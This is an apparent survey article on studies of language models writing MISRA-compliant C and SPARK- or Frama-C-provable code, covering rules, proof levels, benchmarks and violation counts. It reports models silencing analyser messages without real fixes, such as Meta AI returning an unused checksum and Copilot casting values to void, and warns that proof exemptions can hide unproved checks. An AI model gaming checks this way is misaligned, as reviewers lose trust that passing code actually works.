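# Experiments with language models writing MISRA-compliant C and SPARK-provable code

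## What MISRA C and SPARK check, and how a model is tested against them

MISRA C is a set of coding guidelines that restricts the C language for use in critical systems such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language with extra notation for stating what a program must do. A tool called GNATprove tries to prove mathematically that the program does what the notation states. Since 2023, researchers and companies have asked large language models to write C that passes MISRA checks, repair C that fails them, add the annotations that a SPARK proof needs, and write whole SPARK programs.

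The question in all of this work is whether a checker can make code from an untrusted model trustworthy. A model's code comes with no guarantees, so Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, propose formal verification. The idea is that if a proof tool accepts the code, the reader no longer has to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. How well this works depends on what the checker's acceptance means, which is rather different for MISRA C and for SPARK.

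### MISRA C: guidelines, categories and deviations

The guidelines come from MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, component suppliers, engineering consultancies and academics. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* traces them to Ford and Land Rover, which found that they were separately writing rules for embedded C in cars. The first edition appeared in 1998, and the current one, MISRA C:2025, is a modest revision published in March 2025. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025), from a tool vendor whose technical specialist chairs the MISRA C Working Group, counts four new guidelines, two deletions and twelve technical changes to existing guidelines. An advisory rule in earlier editions called for a single exit point in each function, but Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that the new edition makes it optional. A function with two return statements may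 therefore count as a violation under an earlier edition but not under the new one, which can change a program's score.

Rule 15.6 is a simple example. It requires braces around the body of every loop and of every `if` or `switch`. Consider this fragment:

```c
if (pressure > LIMIT)
    open_relief_valve();
    stop_pump();
```

Only the first call depends on the test, so the pump stops every time, although the indentation suggests that both calls are conditional. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 15.6* gives this kind of misreading as one reason for the rule, and a stray semicolon that cuts a loop off from its intended body as another. A static analyser, which checks source code without running it, can find every breach of Rule 15.6 from the syntax alone. Adding the braces makes the code comply whether or not `stop_pump()` is inside them, so compliance does not settle where the call belongs.

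MISRA divides its guidelines into rules and directives, and most are rules. Compliance with a rule depends only on the source code. A directive also refers to something outside the code, such as documentation or functional requirements, so an analyser can help check it but may not be able to determine whether the code complies.

Each guideline also has a category, defined in MISRA's compliance document (MISRA, 2020), that determines how violations are treated. Code may never violate a mandatory guideline, and may violate a required one only under a deviation, which is a documented and approved exception. (Rule 15.6 is required, according to IAR's *MISRAC2004-14.8_d*.) Advisory guidelines are recommendations to follow as far as is reasonably practical, and a project must identify violations of them but need not justify each one. A project can tighten these categories, for example by treating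 a required guideline as mandatory, but it cannot loosen a mandatory or required guideline. It can "disapply" an advisory guideline if it records why.

A deviation record names the guideline, the circumstances, the reason and the precautions to take. Access to hardware that standard C cannot reach is an acceptable reason, but not the developer's convenience. A designated technical authority must also approve the deviation. A model could draft the record, but a violation it leaves in the code with a plausible comment is still unapproved.

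Some rules are undecidable: no analyser can determine for every program whether it complies. MISRA's example is the rule against reading a local variable before the program has set it. A function declares `x` without a value, passes the address of `x` to a second function, and returns `x`. Whether the return reads an unset variable depends on what the second function does, and that function may be in another file. More generally, compliance can depend on run-time values or on whether execution reaches a given line. In such cases an analyser can at best report a possible violation. Some analysers report nothing, and MISRA warns that the absence of a message does not necessarily mean the code complies.

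MISRA compliance applies to a project, never to an organisation. The project has to show which guidelines it applied, how it checked each of them, what deviations it approved and how it handled code from outside the project. A benchmark score therefore can't establish compliance, and an experiment can report only that a particular analyser, in a particular configuration, found no violations. Rozenau, who writes for the tool vendor Parasoft, says that MISRA relaxes some advisory guidelines for code from deterministic generators such as Simulink but holds code from language models to the same standard as code written by people.

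### SPARK: contracts, proof and levels of assurance

A SPARK programmer can attach a contract to each subprogram (Ada's term for a procedure or function). The precondition states what the caller must ensure before the call, and the postcondition states what the subprogram must ensure when it returns. GNATprove examines subprograms separately, and when one calls another, it normally uses the called subprogram's contract and ignores its body. *Proof of Program Integrity*, a course from GNATprove's developer, AdaCore, notes an exception for simple local subprograms without contracts, whose bodies GNATprove can analyse at the place of the call.

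GNATprove works in three stages:

- **Check** confirms that the code stays within the SPARK subset, which excludes some error-prone features of Ada and restricts the use of pointers.
- **Flow** traces how data moves through the program and finds, among other things, reads of variables that have no value yet. It follows the paths through the code without considering actual values.
- **Proof** translates the code and its contracts into proof obligations and passes them to automatic theorem provers. A proof obligation is one logical statement that has to be true if the code is correct: this addition cannot overflow, this index lies inside the array, this postcondition holds on return.

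When the provers fail on an obligation, GNATprove reports it, usually as a message of "medium" severity and sometimes with a counterexample. The obligation may be false, which means the program or its contract has a bug. It may be true but need another annotation. Or it may be true and fully annotated but still too hard for the provers, which AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* says happens mostly with floating-point arithmetic and with non-linear integer operations such as division. A model has to work out which explanation applies before it can make a sensible repair.

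Loops usually need the most annotation. The provers cannot step through a loop when the number of passes is unknown in advance, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a property that holds at the same point in every pass. According to AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, GNATprove proves the invariant by induction. It checks that the invariant holds on the first pass, then that it holds on an arbitrary later pass given only that it held on the previous one.

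An invariant can be true and still fail the second check. Suppose a flag starts out true and never changes, and the invariant is "if this is not the first pass, the flag is true". This is correct on every pass. But on the second pass GNATprove may assume only what the invariant established on the first, which is nothing about the flag, so it cannot prove the invariant still holds. It can prove the simpler invariant "the flag is true". The hard part of the job is finding an invariant strong enough that its truth on one pass can be used to prove it on the next, and much of the work with models and SPARK tests this skill.

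How strong the invariant must be depends on what the programmer wants to prove. AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* works through a binary search of a sorted array. An invariant stating that the two search bounds stay inside the array is enough to rule out an invalid index. Proving the postcondition that the value is absent if the search doesn't find it takes a further invariant about where in the array the value could still be.

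AdaCore sorts such goals into five levels of assurance.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | AdaCore's advice on where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK | An intermediate step during adoption |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data and no unintended access to global variables | As much of the code as possible |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow or division by zero | The default target for critical software |
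| Gold | Key safety or security properties hold | The parts of the code that carry those properties |
| Platinum | The code meets contracts that cover all its functional requirements | The few parts with the highest integrity needs |

Silver does not cover running out of memory, which SPARK does not analyze. It is otherwise fairly easy to reach, because it needs few contracts and AdaCore estimates that the provers typically prove 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically. Platinum is rare because it takes so much work. Silver, Gold and Platinum all use the same GNATprove settings and differ only in their contracts, so a clean run looks the same whether the program has hardly any contracts (Silver) or is fully specified (Platinum). Readers have to check the contracts to know what "proved" means for a given program.

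### Exempting code from proof

Real programs contain facts that GNATprove cannot establish, and SPARK gives its users three legitimate ways to deal with them.

`pragma Assume` states a property that GNATprove uses without checking. GCC's *Pragma Assume*, part of the GNAT compiler's reference manual, reserves it for facts about the program's environment. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* gives the example of assuming that a device never runs long enough for its clock counter to overflow.

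A programmer can use `pragma Annotate` to accept a particular check message at a particular place. The programmer labels the message a false positive if the check cannot fail but the provers could not show this, or intentional if the check can fail but this is not a bug, and adds a written reason for reviewers. The choice of label does not affect the analysis. A pragma placed after a whole block or subprogram body applies to everything in it.

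`SPARK_Mode => Off` excludes code from the analysis. Proofs of the code that calls it then assume that its contract holds, so the team has to verify that contract by testing or review.

A mistaken exemption can undermine later proofs, because GNATprove analyses each point in a program assuming that all earlier checks on the path to it succeeded. If a programmer wrongly exempts a division-by-zero check, GNATprove may report later checks on the same path as proved when they could fail. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, part of the company's SPARK process, therefore requires peer review of every justification by `Annotate` or `Assume`. A model's exemptions need the same care, because a model can misuse any of the three to silence a check that it failed to prove.

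### A worked example

Cramer and McIntyre illustrate loop invariants with `Double_Number`, a small procedure that doubles a number by repeatedly adding 2. Their listing has two invariants but no precondition or postcondition. The version below adds both, along with a loop variant, a quantity that must progress on every pass.

```ada
procedure Double_Number (X : in Natural; Result : out Natural) with
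  Pre  => X <= Natural'Last / 2,
  Post => Result = 2 * X
is
   Count : Natural := 0;      --  passes completed so far
begin
   Result := 0;               --  running total
   while Count < X loop
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Result = 2 * Count);
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Count < X);
      pragma Loop_Variant (Increases => Count);
      Result := Result + 2;   --  the addition that can overflow
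      Count  := Count + 1;
   end loop;
end Double_Number;
```

Without the precondition, the addition to `Result` can overflow. `Natural` is Ada's type for whole numbers from zero to `Natural'Last`, which is 2,147,483,647 when integers have 32 bits. If `X` is 1,073,741,824, just over half that limit, then on the final pass `Count` is 1,073,741,823 and `Result` is 2,147,483,646. Adding 2 takes `Result` one past the limit, and the program fails with a run-time error. The obligation "this addition cannot overflow" is therefore false for large `X`, so the listing as Cramer and McIntyre print it cannot reach Silver, however good its invariants are.

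With the precondition in place, the proof runs as follows.

1. *First pass.* `Result` and `Count` are both 0, so `Result = 2 * Count`. The loop has just tested `Count < X`, so that holds too.
2. *Later passes.* Assume that both invariants held on the previous pass. The body then added 2 to `Result` and 1 to `Count`, and 2 × `Count` + 2 equals 2 × (`Count` + 1), so the first invariant still holds. The second holds because the loop has tested its condition again.
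3. *No overflow.* Inside the loop `Count < X`, so `Count + 1` is at most `X`. The new value of `Result` is 2 × (`Count` + 1), which is at most 2 × `X`, and the precondition keeps that within `Natural'Last`.
4. *After the loop.* The loop stops when `Count` is no longer less than `X`. On the last pass `Count` was below `X` and then rose by exactly 1, so it cannot have gone past `X`. It must equal `X`, and `Result` is therefore 2 × `X`, as the postcondition requires. If `X` is 0 the loop never runs, and `Result` is 0.

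A loop invariant in SPARK has to hold only when execution reaches the line where it stands. AdaCore points out that it need not hold on leaving the loop, so `Count < X` is allowed even though it is false when the loop ends. This may surprise readers who know loop invariants from other proof systems. The loop variant is used to prove that the loop ends, which the postcondition can't show because it covers only calls that return. `Count` rises on every pass and cannot rise forever within its type, so the loop must end if there are no run-time errors.

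The precondition also requires every caller of `Double_Number` to show that its argument is small enough, and GNATprove generates a proof obligation for this at each call.

### The generate, check and repair loop

Most of the experiments follow a similar procedure. The researchers give a model a task, which may be a description in English, a C file with known violations, or a SPARK program with missing annotations. A script runs the compiler and the checker on the code the model returns. If they produce any messages, the script sends these back to the model with the failed attempt and asks for another. This repeats until the checker reports nothing or the budget runs out.

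Cramer and McIntyre's tool, Marmaragan, is built around this loop and illustrates the main design choices. A script can ask for several candidates at once, allow several rounds of repair, or both. With *n* candidates per round and *r* repair rounds, the model makes at most *n*(*r* + 1) attempts. The script can pass on the messages alone or, as Marmaragan does, also quote the line of code that each message concerns. Researchers also decide what the model may change. Marmaragan's instructions allow new annotations but forbid any change to what the program does. Letting the model write the contract as well as the code sets a different task, because the model then helps decide what GNATprove will check.

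MISRA checkers give more useful feedback than GNATprove. A MISRA message typically identifies the rule and the line, and a repair such as adding braces is local. GNATprove may add a hint that a loop's invariant should mention a certain variable, but the model still has to work out what the invariant should say about it.

MISRA warns that reworking code late in a project to make it compliant easily introduces new defects, and that the rework may not be worth it for code with a good track record. The warning is about human programmers, but a model that rewrites a function to remove an analyser message can also break the function, and the analyser may not detect the defect.

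### What the experiments count

Researchers report success in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

*Compiles* means that the code is legal in its language. Nearly everything else depends on this, and by itself it establishes little.

*Passes tests* means that the program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs. This is direct evidence of its behaviour, but only on those inputs.

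A common measure of MISRA repair is whether the code has fewer violations afterwards. The count depends on the analyser, the rules in force and the length of the code. It can also mislead when it combines categories, because a model that removes ten advisory violations but introduces a mandatory one lowers the total while making the code unacceptable.

*Has no violations* avoids that problem. For decidable rules, it establishes compliance if the analyser is sound and properly configured. For undecidable rules, whether it establishes compliance depends on how the analyser handles the cases it cannot settle.

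A program *is fully proved* when GNATprove has discharged every obligation. SPARK experiments often score this as all or nothing because, as Cramer and McIntyre explain, the number of unproved checks does not indicate how close a program is to a complete proof. The last unproved check may need one missing line or an entirely different invariant.

A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A C program can have no MISRA violations and still fail every test, because almost none of the MISRA rules concern what a particular program is meant to do. A SPARK program can be correct even when the proof tool fails to prove it.

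A complete SPARK proof is a much stronger result than a clean MISRA report, which shows only that an analyser found no breach of the rules it checked. The proof shows that the code meets its stated contract for every input the precondition allows, provided that the exemptions and other assumptions behind it are sound. It therefore concerns what the program does, which most MISRA rules do not address. But a proof is only as informative as the contract. If the postcondition of `Double_Number` were `Result >= X`, GNATprove could prove the procedure above, but it could also prove one that just copied `X` into `Result`.

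## Controlled tests of MISRA compliance in generated code

In the simplest MISRA experiment, researchers ask a model for new code, run an analyser on it and count the violations. There are few published tests of this kind, and most are small. When simply asked for fully compliant code, models do not reliably produce it, although some come close on easy tasks. The size of the shortfall is harder to judge because counts from different studies are difficult to compare.

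### Six models and two C algorithms

The most direct test for C is *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), from Middle East Technical University in Turkey. In December 2025, Öztop gave two tasks, mainly through web interfaces, to six models: GPT-5.2 (in ChatGPT), DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of Claude Sonnet, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. Each model attempted each task three times, in a new session every time, producing 36 files.

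The first task was CRC16-IBM, a checksum that lets a receiver detect corrupted data. The second was an encoder for Consistent Overhead Byte Stuffing (COBS), which removes zero bytes from a message so that a zero can reliably mark the end of a packet. COBS is harder to write safely because the encoder has to leave a gap before each run of non-zero bytes, come back later to record how far away the next zero was, and never write past the end of the output buffer.

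Both prompts required code that was "fully MISRA C compliant with no violations", but neither included the rules. Öztop compiled each file, ran it on a test input and checked it against MISRA C:2012 with PC-lint Plus 2.0, a commercial analyser. Öztop counted violations only in the algorithm, not in the test code around it.

In the table, "worked" means the file compiled and gave the right output on the first attempt. The violation counts are totals over three files, and none of the violations involved a mandatory guideline.

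| Model | CRC16: worked | CRC16: advisory + required violations | COBS: worked | COBS: advisory + required violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3 of 3 | 2 + 1 | 3 of 3 | 7 + 9 |
| Claude | 3 of 3 | 4 + 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 + 1 |
| DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 3 + 1 | 2 of 3 | 19 + 10 |
| Gemini | 3 of 3 | 1 + 0 | 2 of 3 | 7 + 2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 of 3 | 3 + 3 | 2 of 3 | 27 + 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 of 3 | 2 + 0 | 2 of 3 | 38 + 8 |

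The models did rather well on the checksum task. Gemini's three files had one violation in total, so at least two had none, and at least one of Microsoft Copilot's files must also have had none. Neither model broke a required rule on this task, and advisory violations need no deviation, so a project might have accepted all six files unchanged. Öztop concludes that all six models failed to comply, which is fair for the two tasks together but doesn't reflect these cases.

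COBS was much worse, with 132 violations in 18 files against 23 for the checksum. Just over half of them, 68, were breaches of Rule 15.5, which asks for a single exit point in each function. The models tended to check for bad input first and leave at once if they found any, as in this sketch:

```c
uint16_t crc16(const uint8_t *data, size_t len)
{
    uint16_t crc = 0U;
    if (data == NULL)
    {
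        return 0U;      /* first exit */
    }
    /* ... compute crc over len bytes ... */
    return crc;         /* second exit */
}
```

Öztop attributes the early returns to training data, since they are common in public C code. The report describes them as strictly prohibited, but its tables list the relevant rule, Rule 15.5, as advisory. The rule is optional under MISRA C:2025, so a project following that edition could stop counting about half of the COBS violations without changing the code.

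The next most common faults were 17 variables declared for a whole file when only one function used them (Rule 8.7, advisory) and 15 functions without a visible prior declaration (Rule 8.4, required). These two rules were also the most often broken in the checksum code, and both faults are easy to fix. The most serious fault, pointer arithmetic that could lead outside the array (Rule 18.1), occurred three times. All three cases were in decoders, which ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added although Öztop had asked only for an encoder. The extra code also gave these models more chances to break rules. Violations were counted per file, not per line, so ChatGPT's 16 and Claude's 3 are not directly comparable.

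Claude had the fewest violations on COBS and the least reliable code. Two of its three encoders put extra zeros into the output, although COBS is meant to remove zeros. Öztop takes this as a sign that some models sacrifice working logic for compliance, but the evidence is thin because it comes from three files by one model. Microsoft Copilot had the most violations on COBS and still failed once, while on the checksum Claude had the most violations and passed every test. The result does show that code with few violations can still be broken, so the violation count alone is a poor way to choose a model.

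### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo on truck software

*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) lists a study that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo to generate MISRA-compliant C. The original paper, *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024), does not support that description. Patil and colleagues studied whether the models could write correct C from specifications. They judged the code's style by a shorter set of rules than MISRA and did not count MISRA violations.

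Patil and colleagues used three control modules from the truck maker Scania: a low-fluid warning for the steering, the brake lights, and the backup system for power steering. Scania's programmers had written the originals under internal guidelines largely identical to MISRA C. The researchers described each module in high-level English, in low-level English and in ACSL, a notation for C contracts that plays much the same role as SPARK's. They tried all seven combinations of these descriptions with two models, for a total of 42 attempts, and took the first answer each time without sending back any errors.

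All 21 of GPT-4-turbo's programs compiled, as did 14 of GPT-3.5's 21. The researchers inspected the 35 compilable programs by hand against the "power of 10", a list of ten rules for safety-critical C on matters such as recursion, function length and pointers. They left out the rule that calls for assertions because they considered it unsuitable for automotive code. All 35 programs followed the other nine rules, and GCC gave no warnings.

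This result looks far better than Öztop's, but the test was also far easier. The prompt listed the ten rules. The modules needed no loops, recursion or pointers, so several of the rules did not apply. The models filled in a single function whose types and variables the prompt had already declared, which removed many chances to break the rules.

Nearly all the programs in this study had good style, but they did much worse on correctness. Frama-C, a proof tool for C, proved every goal for only 12 of the 42 attempts, and ten of those were for the power steering module, the smallest of the three. It did not fully prove any program written from high-level English alone. Later Scania studies examine style and correctness together.

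### Generated functions beside production code

A much larger test of C appeared in October 2026. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) from Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO held back 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 of them in C. They gave each model a function's signature, documentation and requirements text, and asked it to write the body. They could then compare the generated function with the one AUMOVIO's engineers had written.

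The team wrote 94 rules for C, inspired by MISRA and the automotive software standard AUTOSAR. Of these, 57 concern coding and 37 concern architecture. They used regular expressions, not a MISRA analyser, to search the code for breaches. Every prompt included the rules, with examples of compliant and non-compliant code.

The models' code broke the coding rules less often than the engineers' production code. The average number of violations per C function was 1.22 for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, 1.63 for Amazon's Nova Pro, 1.80 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.45 for the production code. The production code also did worst on the architecture rules.

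Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against this conclusion, and their explanation is persuasive. Suppose a function receives a pointer that every caller has already checked. An engineer who knows this leaves out a second check, which counts as a violation because the regular expression is applied only to that function. A model adds the check everywhere and scores well. The redundant checks take up memory and complicate worst-case timing analysis, both of which matter in a small controller. On C++, where the rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the lowest violation count on the coding rules, at 0.84 against 1.25 for the best model.

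The team did not compile or test the generated functions, so the number that worked is unknown. Nine AUMOVIO developers who tried the assistant for two weeks were less impressed than one would expect from the scores. When asked how often its output followed the rules, one answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never".

### Evidence from MISRA C++

MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart to MISRA C, has its own rules and numbering. Results under it are therefore only indirect evidence about C, although the two standards cover many of the same problems with types and control flow.

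Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots to write C++ code that implements "popular Checksum algorithms" and fully complies with MISRA C++. The prompt did not specify which algorithms to use, and each chatbot produced one program of 52 to 69 lines. Umer checked the programs with PC-lint Plus 2.2 against the 2008 edition of MISRA C++, because that version of the tool did not support the 2023 edition.

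None of the five programs complied with MISRA. DeepSeek-V3's had the fewest violations, 13, but was the only one that failed to compile. GPT-4o's had 18 violations, Microsoft Copilot's 25, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 32 and Meta AI's 67. Umer reports whether each program built, but not whether any of them computed the right checksums.

Three rules account for more than half of the 155 violations. The models broke Rule 5-0-4, which forbids implicit conversions between signed and unsigned integers, 44 times. They left out `const` on values that never change 27 times (Rule 7-1-1) and applied bitwise operators to signed numbers 15 times (Rule 5-0-21). They broke the single-exit rule, which dominated Öztop's results, once. Checksum code uses many shifts and masks on small integers, and the C++ rules on these are strict, so the task and the MISRA edition probably influenced these results as much as the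 models did.

Umer then asked the models to correct their own code, in two ways. In the first, the prompt quoted one offending line and the rule it broke. Every model removed the violation, but some of the repairs were poor. Meta AI's test program computed three checksums and never used them. When Umer pointed out that the value of `crc8` was unused, the model changed the last line of `main` from `return 0` to `return crc8` and left the other two checksums unused. By convention a program returns zero to report success, so this one now reports failure whenever `crc8` is not zero. Given a similar message, Copilot cast both of its unused variables to `void`, a common way in C++ of marking a value as deliberately ignored. The cast is harmless and silences the message, but the program still doesn't use the checksums.

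Umer tried the second kind of correction on three rules, each time naming the rule in the prompt and asking the model to find and fix every violation of it in the whole program.

| Model | Rule 5-0-4 (signedness) | Rule 7-1-1 (`const`) | Rule 5-0-10 (casts after shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 of 8 | none present | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini | 5 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
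| Meta AI | 4 of 21 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Copilot | none present | 1 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

Together the models found 45 of the 79 violations and fixed 42 of those, so most of the violations left unfixed were ones they had missed. Because an analyser can point out such violations, the result suggests that a model given the analyser's messages should do much better than one reviewing its own code, at least on short programs. Companies have also tried repairing existing industrial code, which is a harder test of the same idea.

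### Putting the rules in the prompt

Öztop and Umer named the standard and relied on what the models had learned about its rules in training. The obvious next step is to supply the rules, but the full text of a MISRA standard is long, and most of its rules are irrelevant to any given program.

The preprint *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tests a compact alternative on MISRA C++:2023. It covers 26 programming tasks and four models, among them GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, with 20 runs per condition. The procedure has four steps:

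1. Each model writes code for the tasks without special instructions, and an analyser with the complete set of MISRA C++:2023 rules checks whatever compiles.
2. The researchers rank the rules that this particular model breaks most often.
3. They condense the wordy official text of the top three, five or ten rules into short, practical instructions.
4. The model does the tasks again with these instructions in the prompt.

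The most frequent violation at first was of an advisory rule that discourages standard integer type names such as `int`, because the size of an `int` varies between machines. A condensed instruction might read "write `std::int32_t`, not `int`", which a model can follow without knowing the reason for the rule.

Without the instructions, the four models produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. The instructions cut this by 44% to 83%, depending on the model and the number of rules. GPT-5 and o3 had the best results, with 3.9 to 4.5 violations per thousand lines. All the reductions were statistically significant. Violations of rules that were not in the instructions also fell.

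This is the best evidence so far that the content of the prompt matters, because the same models did the same tasks with and without the rules. Zinovyeva and colleagues also put rules in every prompt, but they ran no comparison without them, so their figures do not isolate the effect of the rules. However, one advisory rule dominated the initial violations, and a single instruction about type names may have produced much of the headline improvement. A reduction of the same size in violations of required rules would matter much more.

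The preprint also measured whether the programs passed functional tests. Effects were small overall, but the pass rate fell significantly in two cases, GPT-4.1 with three instructions and o3 with ten. Extra rules can evidently interfere with a model's performance on the task, but there are only two such cases, one of them with the shortest list, so there is no clear pattern. The preprint recommends starting with three or five rules and adding more only while the code still compiles and passes its tests. Instead of putting the rules in prompts, Gou, Yao and colleagues train models on an analyser's results, in a framework called CertiCoder.

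### Fewer violations and full compliance

A single violation of a required rule makes a project non-compliant unless an approved deviation covers it, and the average number of violations is a poor guide to how many programs contain one.

An 83% reduction in violations of required rules can still leave every program non-compliant. If a model writes 100 programs with 6 such violations each, the reduction lowers the total from 600 to 102. If those 102 are spread evenly, every program still has at least one.

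The remaining violations could also be concentrated in a minority of programs. If 17 programs had 6 violations each, they would account for all 102, and the other 83 programs would have none. The headline figure would be the same as if the violations were more spread out. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting the share of programs with no violations, but this is not among the preprint's primary outcomes, which are violations per thousand lines, the compile rate and the pass rate.

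Longer programs are also more likely to contain a violation. At 4 violations per thousand lines, a 50-line function has 0.2 violations on average, so at least four in five such functions must be clean. At the same rate, a 5,000-line module averages 20 violations and is almost certain to contain at least one. Good results on short benchmark tasks therefore do not carry over to whole projects, even if the violation rate per line stays the same.

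The reduction is still useful because someone has to deal with each violation, and 102 repairs are much less work than 600. The preprint says that full verification requires dedicated compliance tools.

### How far the counts depend on the checker

Umer's five programs have 155 violations in 314 lines, or about 490 per thousand lines. The preprint's models started at between 23 and 29 per thousand. Newer models and different tasks may explain part of this almost twentyfold gap, but probably not all of it. The studies also used different editions of the standard, and Umer's detailed listings show that a count can grow quickly for reasons that have little to do with safety.

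One line of ChatGPT's program, a test array of eight constants such as `0xDE`, accounts for 12 of the program's 18 violations. PC-lint Plus treats each constant as a signed number that the program converts to an unsigned one, and reports eight violations of Rule 5-0-4. For the four larger constants, it also reports a conversion to a smaller type, under Rule 5-0-6. Copilot marked the constants in its own test array as unsigned with the suffix `U`, and had no violations of either rule.

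The same fault can also break several rules. The three unused checksums in Meta AI's test program each broke four rules on unused variables and values, for a total of 12 violations.

Most of ChatGPT's violations were in test code, which Öztop's method excludes. That method would have cut its total from 18 to at most 2, only one of them against a required rule. Gemini would have benefited less, because eight of its ten violations of Rule 5-0-4 were in the checksum functions themselves. Leaving out test code would considerably change the gaps between the models, and perhaps their ranking.

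Öztop and Umer each used only one analyser, so their results do not show how another tool would have scored the same files. Two good tools should agree on a rule such as the single-exit rule, but they could more easily disagree on undecidable rules. Rule 18.1, on pointers that leave their array, is undecidable and is also the most safety-relevant rule in Öztop's list.

Running the code can help with such faults. Mahmud and four co-authors (2026) object that most security evaluations of generated C++ use only static analysis, which produces warnings without confirming that anything goes wrong at run time. Their benchmark of 8,918 C++ programs, written by people and by three open-weight models, adds functional tests and run-time checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour. It does not measure MISRA compliance. No published MISRA test of generated C has combined a full analyser with such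 tests and checks.

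## Automotive C checked against both coding rules and a formal specification

Formal proof is another way to check whether C that follows coding rules also works. In a small group of Swedish studies, researchers ask models to write C modules. A proof tool checks the code against a formal specification of what the module must do, and an analyser or a human reviewer looks for breaches of coding rules.

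The software comes from Scania's trucks. Much of the work is part of a joint project between Scania, KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the research centre AI Sweden. Sweden's innovation agency funded the project from November 2023 to November 2026, according to AI Sweden's *FormAI*. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the C in Scania's control modules roughly corresponds to MISRA C, with extra conventions and rules. Code that breaks the coding rules in these studies therefore does not always violate MISRA.

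### The 2024 pipeline

The approach goes back to spec2code, a pipeline that Patil and colleagues proposed alongside their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. It has four steps:

1. An engineer describes a module in English and in ACSL, the contract notation for C.
2. A model writes the C.
3. A compiler checks the code, and then the proof tool Frama-C tries to prove that it meets the ACSL contract.
4. Any errors or counterexamples go back into the prompt, and the model tries again. Failed and proved programs also become training data for the model.

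Patil and colleagues tried only the first three steps.

An ACSL contract is written in a comment above a C function. Its `requires` clause states the precondition, its `ensures` clause states the postcondition, and its `assigns` clause lists the memory the function may change. Frama-C works backwards from the postcondition to calculate what must be true at the start of the function for the postcondition to hold at the end. It then uses automatic provers to check that the precondition guarantees this.

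Scania's brake lights show how much the different descriptions can leave out. The high-level English says that a brake light request must turn the lights on. The low-level English adds that this depends on the truck's operating state and supply voltage. In ACSL, with simplified names, the low-level requirement looks like this:

```c
/*@ ensures (state == NORMAL || state == EMERGENCY_LIMITED)
            && voltage != LOW  ==>  brake_light_enabled == TRUE; */
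```

The arrow means "implies". A model that is given only the high-level sentence has no information about the voltage, which helps explain why Frama-C never fully proved a program written from high-level English alone. The contract also has a gap, since by itself it would accept brake lights that are always on. The module has 17 such statements.

Longer prompts did not reliably help. For the steering fluid warning, Frama-C proved all 33 goals for the program GPT-4-turbo wrote from ACSL alone. Whenever the prompt also included English, some goals went unproved. For the brake lights, the only fully proved program came from the two English descriptions without ACSL. But each model wrote only one program per combination, at a setting that adds randomness, so these differences may be due to chance.

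Patil and colleagues also simplified the task. The models tended to misuse ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, so the researchers turned them into ordinary variables. They used global variables in place of the calls through which a real module exchanges data with the rest of the truck.

*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) tested the fourth step, feedback, on other code. Its tool writes several candidate programs and then repeatedly improves them using messages from the compiler and the verifier. The tool solved 13 of 15 programming-competition problems, which are self-contained and involve none of the company conventions that a truck module depends on.

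### Ten models and three vehicle modules

*Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Ten models wrote code for three safety-critical vehicle modules, using four prompting techniques. A zero-shot prompt gives only the task, and a one-shot prompt adds a worked example. The researchers tried each with and without chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. This produced 800 programs per module, or 20 for each pairing of model and technique if the programs were divided evenly.

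The proof succeeded for 540 of the 800 programs for one module (67.5%), but for only 59 of 800 (7.4%) and 46 of 800 (5.8%) for the other two. Because the first module accounts for 84% of all successes, the overall success rate of 27% is far from the rate for any single module.

These figures also pool ten models, so they don't show how good the best one was, which would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model. If the programs were split evenly, each model wrote 80 per module. The 59 successes on the second module could then be about six from each model, or nearly all from one model that succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

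Sevenhuijsen and colleagues used an industrial static analyser and human reviewers to check the programs against non-functional requirements, which concern how code is written and organised. The programs frequently met these requirements, even though more than nine in ten programs for the two harder modules did not pass the proof. The 2024 programs showed the same contrast between style and correctness. A model can learn style rules from other code because they are mostly local and the same for every module, whereas the required behaviour is specific to each module.

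### Why some modules are harder

The 2024 results split in much the same way. Frama-C fully proved 10 of 14 programs for the power steering backup, but only 1 of 14 each for the steering fluid warning and the brake lights. These modules have no loops, so loop invariants, the usual difficulty in SPARK, cannot explain the difference.

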